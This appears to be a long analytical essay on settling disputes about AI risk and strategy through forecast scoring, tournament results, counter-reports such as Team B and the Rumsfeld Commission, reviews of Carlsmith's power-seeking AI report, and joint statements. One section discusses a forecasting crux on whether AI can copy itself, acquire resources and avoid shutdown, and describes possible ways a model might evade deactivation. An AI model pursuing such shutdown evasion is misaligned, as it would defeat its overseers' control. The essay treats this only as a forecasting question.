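The evaluator question from the 2023 study, with medians of 25 per cent for the concerned group and 1 per cent for the skeptics, makes a good comparison. With base-10 logarithms, the two median participants would score as follows:

| Outcome | Brier, concerned | Brier, skeptic | Log, concerned | Log, skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
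| Evaluators find the capabilities | 0.56 | 0.98 | −0.60 | −2.00 |
| No such finding | 0.06 | 0.0001 | −0.12 | −0.004 |

On this single question, the Brier and log scores always rank the two participants the same way, but over several questions they can rank them differently. Suppose there are ten such questions, the concerned participant gives 25 per cent to each and the skeptic gives 1 per cent, and one of the ten events happens. The skeptic wins on the average Brier score, 0.098 to 0.113, but the concerned participant wins on the average log score, −0.17 to −0.20.

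The log rule penalises a confident mistake much more severely than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0 per cent to something that then happens has no finite score, so an organiser who uses this rule should refuse forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent. The log rule suits disputes about small probabilities. The Brier score is easier to explain and depends less on one bad miss. An organiser can publish both but has to name the official one in advance, because choosing the rule after the outcomes are known could decide who wins.

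Anyone can score well on easy questions, so each score needs a comparison. The two sides should answer the same questions, and the organiser should also score a few simple rules on those questions, such as "nothing will change" and "the recent trend will continue".

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either of these simple rules on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, partly because many of those questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The resolved questions, 38 of 172, covered subjects including AI, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

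Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not outperform the trend rule.

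The AI questions went worse. Both groups had given low probabilities to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
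| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad was the largest surprise. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, about five years before the experts' median date of 2030 and ten years before the superforecasters' date of 2035. Their Brier scores for that outcome would be similarly poor, at 0.84 and 0.95. The log scores, −1.07 and −1.64, more clearly reflect that the experts gave the event almost four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

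Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts' larger errors here may help explain why neither group was more accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress, which counts against a general rule that forecasters underestimate technology.

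The four AI results are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Three are language models' scores, and rapid progress in the same underlying technology probably contributed to all four. A forecaster who misjudged that progress in 2022 would have been wrong about all of them for the same reason.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), can reveal such mistakes sooner because it collects new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the organisers sought people policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

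In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, a question it had first answered nine months earlier. It used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

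Individual answers changed more than these averages show. About 15 per cent of people went up by more than one level, and 11 per cent went down by more than one. The change suggests that many panellists now think they were too cautious in 2025, but nobody can score either answer until 2040.

Another forecast from the same round could be checked sooner. METR, the AI testing organisation, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent success, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an estimate of 3.1 hours. In 18 days, the record had risen by most of the increase that both groups expected by the end of the year.

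That is good evidence that the panel again underestimated the pace of progress, but its forecasts were for the end of the year and can't be scored until a later figure is available. This is also only one measure, and it covers only software tasks. A panel can underestimate how well models do on tests and still be right, or even too optimistic, about how quickly companies and governments put them to use.

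Superforecasters no longer predict slower progress than experts on every question. They expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. That forecast is about when more than half the panel will agree that such AI exists, so members who expect their colleagues to be hard to convince should give a later date than the one when they think it will arrive.

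The panel's question about government control is its most instructive so far for an organiser interested in AI strategy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and median superforecaster each gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

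The institute did not count the directive, because Anthropic had already released the models. It applied the rule as written and explained its decision publicly, as a judge should. But the directive was a striking example of a government withholding powerful AI, and the question's wording excluded it. If the same directive had come a few weeks earlier, the question might have resolved as "yes".

LEAP has also held a round on security and geopolitics. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes another round, which included questions about the building of very large data centres, company valuations and hiring. In the risk round, China appears mainly in the baseline for a question about how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit classes as authoritarian. There are currently two, China and Russia. If AI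 progress is rapid, the median expert gives a chance of about 25 per cent that the number will reach four or more by 2040. This question has a clear data source, but it can't help resolve a dispute about the Chinese government's aims.

### Where four of the 2023 cruxes stand

The evaluator question is still the hardest to judge. Its written criteria require evidence, from real conditions or a close simulation, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR's result for Mythos does not meet them because it measures the length of software tasks the model can complete, not these abilities. An alarming incident would meet them only if an evaluator concluded from it that the models have all three abilities.

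The third ability is especially ambiguous. Avoiding deactivation might require a model to rent servers from several companies, so that a copy survives when one company closes an account, or it might require the model to break into secure computers and hold out against a government that is trying to remove it. The criteria leave the standard to the evaluator, and if evaluators disagree, a panel has to work out what most of them believe. A skeptic who had the second case in mind would have little reason to change their forecast after a finding based on the first.

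The crux about an international AI safety body had not been met by February 2026. It requires an organisation that has a budget of at least $20 million, verifies compliance with AI standards, includes the United States and China, and has leaders whom alignment experts consider well informed about extreme risks. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave such a body a 25 per cent chance of existing by 2030, and the median skeptic gave it 15 per cent. Sentinel, a forecasting team that monitors global risks, put the chance of a roughly similar body at 6.6 per cent in February 2026. Its question had a deadline of 2029 and also counted a treaty agreeing to create such a body. The team noted that the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI.

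The answer to the question about required testing also depends on exactly what a government does. The June 2026 directive showed that Washington was willing to intervene, but it restricted who could use two models, which is different from requiring tests before deployment. The two groups' medians were 70 points apart on this question, so the answer will heavily affect their scores.

A crux about AI forecasting can't resolve before 2030, because it requires a contest that year in which an AI system and a team of ten superforecasters answer the same 100 questions. Half the questions would be on subjects with long data series, such as the price of oil, and half on subjects without them, such as a close mayoral election in a small town. The AI would have to get a better Brier score than the team's median forecast. The concerned group gave this a 33 per cent chance and the skeptics gave it 19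 per cent.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes AI forecasters as nearly as accurate as top humans and improving rapidly. The team's median is probably harder to beat, since it improved so much on individual accuracy in the 2022 tournament. Researchers track progress with a standard test, ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced to compare AI systems on a common set of questions. But people dispute how to read forecasts about it. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the institute's summary of one LEAP round made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint is a good reason to check a summary against the forecasts themselves.

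### Whether people update as they predicted

People who make a conditional forecast are also predicting how their own view will change if the condition is met. The 2023 study contains no evidence on whether participants will change their forecasts as they predicted, because it ended long before the cruxes were due to resolve. LEAP's panellists revised their views when asked the same question again, but they had not said beforehand which events would cause them to do so.

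A follow-up could test this by asking the same 22 people for a new forecast soon after each crux resolves, and ideally just before as well. By 2030 participants will have seen seven years of other news, so comparing their new forecast only with the one from 2023 would mix the effect of the crux with the effect of that news. The organiser should collect each new forecast before reminding participants of their old one, because some will want to look consistent.

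The comparison is harder because people can understand a conditional forecast in two ways. If the US government passes strict AI rules, the rules themselves might reduce the danger, but their passage might also mean that something frightening had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants took such clues into account, though the instructions did not tell them to. If the rules pass for an ordinary reason, a participant can fairly decline to revise their forecast as they had predicted. An organiser can prepare for this by asking participants to write down the circumstances they have in mind.

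### What a short-run record says about the long run

The tournament's accuracy scores give a neutral reader little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of various long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently favour high or low estimates of risk.

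This is reasonable evidence against a strong link but not against a modest one. With only 38 questions, many of them about slow trends, luck has a large effect on accuracy scores, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. Few of the questions tested the kind of reasoning that divides the camps on AI.

The evaluator question would be more relevant. A finding of dangerous capabilities would be strong evidence that the concerned group understood AI capabilities better, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence for the skeptics. The concerned group's median forecast puts the chance of such a finding at 25 per cent, and the skeptics' puts it at 1 per cent. Someone who initially trusted the two forecasts equally would put 96 per cent of their trust in the concerned group's forecast after a positive finding (25 / 26). Without one, they would put 57 per cent in the skeptics' forecast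 (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.75)).

That trust applies to a forecast about evaluators and the year 2030. To extend it to 2100, the reader needs some reason to think that both forecasts rest on the same reasoning. Skeptics could be badly wrong about how soon AI will be able to copy itself and still be right that killing everyone is hard. Likewise, a decade of slow AI progress would not refute an argument about what happens once AI surpasses humans.

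Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described the general difficulty as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". When the next tournament questions resolve in 2030, the institute will be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record on the 2030 questions should affect trust in a forecast for 2100.

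Disputes about AI strategy are well suited to this kind of check because many of the forecasts can be scored within a few years. If two analysts disagree about what China's capability lag will be at the end of 2028, scoring their forecasts will directly test the claims they disagreed about.

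## Commissioning a counter-report

A sponsor can commission a counter-report when forecasts cannot settle a dispute. The sponsor must decide which assessment to contest, who will write the counter-report, what evidence the writers will see, whether the original authors can reply, who will judge the result, and what to publish.

Two US exercises on foreign missiles, in 1976 and 1998, are useful precedents because much of the paperwork is now public.

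### Choosing the assessment

A good target is influential and makes claims specific enough to be wrong. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition with China, is an example. It argues that US export controls have been "incredibly successful", and that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier through their own talent and two workarounds: access to restricted American chips, either smuggled into China or rented in data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic thinks the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington blocks both workarounds. The company has a commercial interest here, because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones.

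Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A counter-report can check that forecast and the claim that export controls have held China back, but it should not examine the preference for democracies to lead in AI.

The sponsor should read existing criticism before paying anyone. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of dogmatism, including an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complains that Anthropic advised tougher measures instead of dialogue.

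Both charges are overstated. Anthropic discusses the arguments that controls push China to build its own chips and that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient, though it rejects both quickly. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expects to go better if the United States has a large lead. A counter-report is worth the money only if it checks the sources behind each claim and works out how the conclusion changes if some of the claims are wrong.

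### Choosing the authors: the 1976 Team B exercise

By 1975, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, believed that US agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear weapons. It wanted outside experts to challenge the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint annual report on those weapons. William Colby, then head of US intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

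There were three B teams. One assessed the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another assessed Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third assessed Soviet strategic objectives. People usually mean the third when they say "Team B".

The third team had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates implied, but not whether those aims might be more modest. The team stated this in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), and acknowledged that its members were chosen for the "more somber view" they were known to take of the Soviet threat.

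Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team. In *Team B* (1986), Pipes recalled asking officials whether he was to act as a judge or an advocate. They told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could. He took two of his nine colleagues from a CIA list and recommended the other seven. Pipes stressed that the CIA, not the advisory board, had searched for the experts. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* (1978) records that board members also took an active part in choosing them.

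The team seems to have formed its view early. According to the CIA's minutes, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members agreed on 18 August to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Their library of intelligence documents would not be complete until 23 August. Several members had worked on Soviet weapons for years, including Daniel Graham, who had just retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, so their early agreement doesn't prove that they ignored the evidence. But this group was very unlikely to report that the estimate was about right.

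The team concluded that the Soviet Union sought superiority in every branch of its armed forces, and that its leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It blamed the agencies for "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. American strategists saw nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent, so the agencies had assumed Soviet leaders did too.

Senators later disagreed about whether the selection was fair. The committee thought the selection had made the outcome "predetermined" and wanted future panels to represent a broad range of views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies could already record their dissent in the estimate. Malcolm Wallop replied that dissenters had long been confined to "little footnotes". Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable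 to choose people who disagreed with the estimators, since the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading.

Moynihan was right about the choice of authors, because a panel with a broad range of views would write a review rather than a counter-report. But his argument does not justify asking a question with only one welcome answer.

The technical teams were more useful than the famous team on Soviet objectives. The Senate committee found that the technical teams had a productive exchange with the agencies' analysts, while the discussion of Soviet objectives involved little give and take on the broader issues. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue against prominent opponents. The objectives team also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although the sponsors had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

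This should worry anyone planning a counter-report on Beijing's intentions, because a one-sided team can build much of its case on such a question before finding a fact that contradicts it. The arms control official Paul Warnke thought the problem could not be solved. In a passage quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, he wrote that outsiders obviously could not produce useful "independent" analysis of strategic objectives. That overstates the problem, because outsiders are often well placed to notice mirror-imaging.

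### Whether Team B was right

The official estimates had contained serious errors. In 1964, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a CIA history by the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff. The agencies had assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and Team B was right to criticise that assumption.

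Its defenders credit it with more than this. Moynihan wrote in 1978 that the team's main idea, that Moscow intended to surpass the United States in strategic arms, had gone "from heresy to respectability". The National Institute for Public Policy reprinted parts of the report in *From the Archives* (2025), with an introduction arguing that some of the errors the report had identified still affect US assessments of adversaries.

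But the agencies had already begun to correct themselves. Team B acknowledged that the estimates of the previous two years had been more realistic. According to Pipes, the CIA had also raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8 to 11–13 per cent of national output before the exercise began.

Some of the team's own claims held up poorly. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the journalist Fareed Zakaria later put the true number at 235. The team was also puzzled that, after so much research, the Soviet navy had no visible new system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the navy might already have deployed one without US intelligence noticing. That reasoning allows an analyst to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of danger. The team had a stronger argument when it objected that the estimate had almost ruled out Soviet success for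 ten years.

Later evidence about Soviet motives is mostly unfavourable to Team B. According to the History News Network, former Soviet officials told interviewers that the Soviet leadership had felt insecure even when it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, because it thought the Americans were aggressive. These officials had some reason to present their old policies as defensive. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Garthoff's judgment that virtually all of the team's criticisms proved wrong.

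The team identified a real weakness in the agencies' reasoning, but it also supplied a wanted answer, replacing one doubtful assumption about Soviet leaders with another. A few weeks after the exercise, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) still asked whether to discard the team's report or treat it as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction". Readers had trouble separating the good criticism from the exaggeration, partly because few of the team's claims included a date or a probability.

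### A balanced panel: the 1998 Rumsfeld Commission

Congress tried a different kind of selection in the 1990s. A 1995 intelligence estimate had concluded that hostile states such as North Korea were unlikely to develop missiles that could threaten the United States before 2010. Critics thought the analysts had underrated foreign help and the chance that a country might buy a long-range missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* lists these complaints and says they led to the next step.

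Congress ordered two responses in the same defence bill. One was a review of the estimate by a panel led by Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA. According to the Arms Control Association, the panel criticised parts of the estimate but rejected the charge that politics had shaped it, and reaffirmed its main conclusion.

The other response was a nine-member commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. Congressional leaders of both parties nominated the members, according to the commission's executive summary. The members included Paul Wolfowitz, who had been on Team B, and the physicist Richard Garwin, a prominent critic of missile defence. All nine agreed on the conclusions.

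The Rumsfeld Commission's report, *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, warned that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means to do so. It added that Washington might not know about the decision for several of those years.

The commission answered a different question from the 1995 estimate. The estimate was about what was likely by a certain date, while the commission considered how quickly a country could act once it had decided to. They could both be right, but readers could easily compare "five years" with "2010" and conclude that the commission had refuted the estimate. Spring (1998), in *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment*, wrote that the commission had corrected an error. The CIA still thought that such a threat was probably a decade away, according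 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. Thielmann, in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, accused Rumsfeld of ignoring the careful views of professional analysts in favour of highly unlikely worst cases.

Events have partly supported both sides. On 31 August 1998, North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. Its third stage surprised US analysts, which is consistent with the commission's warning about surprise. But North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017, so the forecast for 2010 held.

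The five-year claim is much harder to check because the five years start with a secret decision. If no missile appears, a defender can always reply that the government has not decided to build one. A counter-report on AI would have the same problem if it claimed that China could match the best American models within two years of choosing to.

The commission usefully corrected overconfidence about how much warning the United States would get. It also gave supporters of missile defence in Congress the alarming conclusion they wanted. Its balanced membership did not prevent this, because its mandate to assess the "nature and magnitude" of the threat left open whether to describe the likely threat or the worst possible one. A sponsor should specify which one it wants estimated.

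### Whether the authors must believe their case

Pipes and his colleagues believed what they wrote. A sponsor could instead hire able writers to argue for a view they don't hold, as lawyers do. The 2001 experiments by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers suggest this would be less useful. A sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three versions of a devil's advocate did.

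A sponsor should commission a counter-report from people who already believe its case and whose earlier publications show it. Readers know that the sponsor paid for the report, and may otherwise suspect even a sincere author of arguing for the money. Sincere dissenters have also usually spent years with the evidence and heard the obvious replies.

Team B shows that sincere people can be badly wrong, and committed authors have trouble noticing the weaknesses in their own argument. The sponsor can ask candidates which of the assessment's claims they accept and what evidence would make them abandon their objection. Someone who can't answer the second question is a poor choice, even if their publications are impressive.

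Payment can also bias the result even if nobody tells the authors what to conclude. An author who hopes for another commission will try to guess which conclusion would please the sponsor. A fixed fee, due on delivery whatever the conclusion, removes part of this incentive. It doesn't prevent bias in the sponsor's choice of authors, so the sponsor should also publish a list of everyone it approached and the reasons for its choice.

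### Giving the authors evidence and time

Team B worked from the same classified data as the official analysts, and the Rumsfeld Commission was entitled to full cooperation from the defence secretary and the head of US intelligence. People who challenge a company's paper have no right to similar access or cooperation. For example, Anthropic writes that Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, but outsiders can't inspect the American companies' records of those accounts.

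The authors should ask for such records and list every request that a company refuses, so that readers can see which claims no independent person has checked. A refusal doesn't show that a claim is false, since the company may have good security reasons.

Some important evidence is public but little used. Team B complained that the agencies relied on satellites and other technical sources while neglecting what Soviet officials wrote, especially for internal audiences. Its recommendation to study such texts was sound. A counter-report on China needs at least one team member who can read policy documents and technical papers in Chinese and knows which are authoritative.

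Authors also need enough time to use the evidence. Team B had twelve weeks, and several members could offer only one or two days a week. Team B acknowledged in its report that this was too little time and that the work suffered.

### Letting the original author reply: the Carlsmith reviews

Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 study of AI risk, had earlier paid for research and then opened it to criticism. Joe Carlsmith, one of its analysts, wrote *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* (2021) on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. He presented the report as his own view rather than his employer's.

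Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into several steps, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. A later summary, *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, gives his result as roughly 5 per cent by 2070.

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI safety researchers and other outsiders to review the draft. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their comments and his replies, and tabulates each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. The estimates ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

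Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps helps explain the wide range. In an invented example with five steps, someone who gives each step 55 per cent gets a total of 5 per cent, while someone who gives each 80 per cent gets 33 per cent, and someone who gives each 30 per cent gets 0.2 per cent. Moderate disagreements at each step can thus produce totals more than a hundred times apart. A sponsor should ask dissenters for the probability of each step as well as the total, so that readers can see where the disagreement begins.

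A shared list of steps also restricts critics, because a reviewer who fills in someone else's steps has already accepted much of that person's framing. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear and well-reasoned but objected to its structure. Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as requiring a series of conditions to hold. Soares thought it might be more natural to treat survival that way, since there are many separate routes to disaster. A counter-report lets a dissenter start from a different structure, which is a good reason to pay for one even when careful reviews already exist.

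Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent about a year after the report. The timing doesn't show whether the reviews persuaded him.

Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and solicited the reviews, so it could have steered the work toward the answer it wanted. But it approached people whose estimates were far above and below his, and their objections are public. This is reassuring, although a sponsor can also choose critics who make the original author look moderate. An independent person could reduce that risk by choosing some of the reviewers.

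An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to have it published in this format. One missing review probably matters little, but readers will see a misleading sample if critics with unpopular opinions are more likely to withhold their names or their work. The sponsor should agree with each reviewer on the form of publication before the work begins.

Team B recommended that future adversary teams send their reports directly to the president and senior ministers, and that other agencies be free to criticise the reports afterwards but not revise them. This would stop officials from weakening the conclusions, but it would also let simple mistakes through. A better rule would let the original authors correct facts in the draft counter-report and publish a reply, but not change its conclusions.

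### Judging the report and publishing it

The Senate committee examined how both teams had worked but did not try to decide whose estimates were correct. Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of opposing arguments without asking which is accurate. He was right in principle, but in 1978 the committee had no good way to find out what Soviet leaders intended.

A sponsor can have independent readers decide now whether the sources support each disputed claim, and have someone score the forecasts later. These readers have a narrower role than the neutral arbiter of an adversarial collaboration, because they see the work only once it is finished. The sponsor should still appoint them before the report exists. Moynihan warned that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased. They will say the same of readers appointed afterwards.

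Team B discussed publication too late, on 2 December 1976, when its members were making minor changes to the report and a CIA official had already refused to declassify it. Pipes wanted to reach the largest possible audience, while Wolfowitz feared that opponents would use selective leaks to discredit the team. On 26 December, the New York Times published an account of the exercise.

The Senate committee could not establish who had leaked the details, but it found the press coverage garbled and one-sided. It rejected a press claim that the team had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes the historian Anne Hessing Cahn, who blamed the leaks on conservatives determined to end détente with Moscow. Wallop called the suggestion that Team B had benefited from the leaks "pure innuendo".

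The Rumsfeld Commission handled publication better. It issued an unclassified summary of a classified report that, according to the summary, ran to more than 300 pages. Readers still could not check most of the evidence. A counter-report on AI strategy should use public sources wherever possible and clearly mark any confidential evidence, so that readers know how much they must take on trust.

### Terms for a counter-report on Anthropic's paper

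The terms below are a draft. The sponsor can change the deadlines and word limits but should settle them before signing a contract with the authors.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the evidence support Anthropic's claims that export controls have held back Chinese AI developers, that these developers stay close by using restricted chips and distillation, and that closing both routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028? The authors will distinguish what they think likely from what they think merely possible. |
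| Exclusions | The report will not discuss Anthropic's motives or whether democracies ought to lead in AI. |
| Authors | The sponsor will appoint two or three people who doubted at least one of these claims in print before 14 May 2026. At least one must read Chinese and one must know the chip industry. All will disclose their income from AI companies, chip makers and governments. |
| Evidence | The authors will check the paper's sources, ask Anthropic for any unpublished data behind its claims and list the requests it refuses. |
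| Forecasts | The authors will give probabilities for the capability lag at the end of 2028 on a named measure, first assuming that Washington closes both routes and then assuming that it does not. |
| Concessions | The authors will list the claims they accept and the strongest evidence against their own case. |
| Deadline | The authors will deliver a draft within six months and a final text six weeks later. |
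| Reply | Anthropic will have four weeks to correct facts in the draft. It may also publish a reply of up to 3,000 words with the report. |
| Judges | Before the work starts, Anthropic and the authors will each name one reader, and those two will choose a third. The three will rule on whether the sources support each disputed claim. |
| Payment | The sponsor will pay a fixed fee on delivery, whatever the authors conclude. |
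| Publication | The sponsor will publish the report, the reply and the ruling together within two months of receiving the final text. If it does not, the authors may publish them. The sponsor will report the forecast scores by 31 March 2029. |

The forecasts need two conditions because Anthropic's longer lead depends on a change in policy. If Washington leaves the routes open and the lead stays short, Anthropic can fairly say that nobody followed its advice. The counter-report also needs a measure of the lead, because Anthropic gives it in months without naming one. Its writers should propose one early and ask Anthropic whether it would accept the result.

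If Anthropic declines to take part, the sponsor could ask a researcher who has argued for tighter controls to write the reply and name a reader. The exchange would be less informative about distillation, because Anthropic holds much of the evidence, but nearly as informative about chip production.

The same terms should apply to a counter-report on ChinAI's critique of the paper. This time the sponsor would appoint people who had supported tighter controls in print, and the newsletter's author would have the right to reply. The appointees would test the critique's factual objections to Anthropic's account of the competition, but not its comparison with religious dogma. Science and Technology Daily's article is less suitable because its headline claim is that anxiety drives Anthropic, and the terms exclude claims about motives.

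One sponsor could commission both reports at the same time, with equal fees and deadlines. This would be a sensible precaution for a chip maker that wants to sell to China, or for a foundation that has long campaigned for export controls. Readers would have good reason to distrust either sponsor if it paid only for the report that challenged its opponents.

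## Joint statements, public debates and bets

A counter-report on the terms above would take most of a year, and the 2023 study of AI risk took eight weeks of work from 22 people. Joint statements, public debates and bets require far less work, and any of them can be enough for a narrower purpose.

### A joint statement by rival forecasters

In April 2025, two groups published widely read and opposed accounts of where AI is heading. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed 11 points on which both camps agree. Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors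 helped write it.

The essay came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. Members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. According to a note in Asterisk, which published the essay, Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with the others. They rewrote it until everyone agreed that it represented their views. Carlini, who had written neither of the original accounts, acted partly as an arbiter, but the essay did not commit either camp to a test.

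Much of the agreement concerns the years before "strong AGI", which the essay defines as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and cheaper. Both camps think that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI will behave much like other technologies until it does. They think AI systems could outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also support independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, and they oppose giving current AI systems control of critical infrastructure.

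The two groups still disagree about how strong AGI could come about. Kapoor and Narayanan think developers can't build it in a laboratory because it would need feedback from real-world use, which limits the pace of development. They expect people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, and expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

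The essay does not name an observation that would separate these views before strong AGI arrives, though its authors wrote that such measures would be valuable and that they were working on some. Kapoor and Narayanan came closest to naming one when they accepted that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan kept this condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote where he defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" that happens.

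An organiser could turn this into a crux by specifying how much faster research would have to become. Evidence that AI does some of the work isn't enough, because both camps expect that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes a loop in which coding agents already accelerate research and research produces better agents, but either camp could accept that description without changing its mind.

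The joint predictions are also hard to score, because many describe an outcome only as "possible" or as one that would not greatly surprise anyone. Two camps can also make the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. By contrast, Observer reported that the *AI 2027* team estimated in February 2026 that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario.

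A joint statement is enough for a government that wants to know which measures people would support regardless of which camp is right. It can also save an organiser from wasting effort on the wrong questions. These two camps expect much the same things until 2029, so most cruxes that resolve before then would probably do little to show which camp is right.

### A public debate on chip controls

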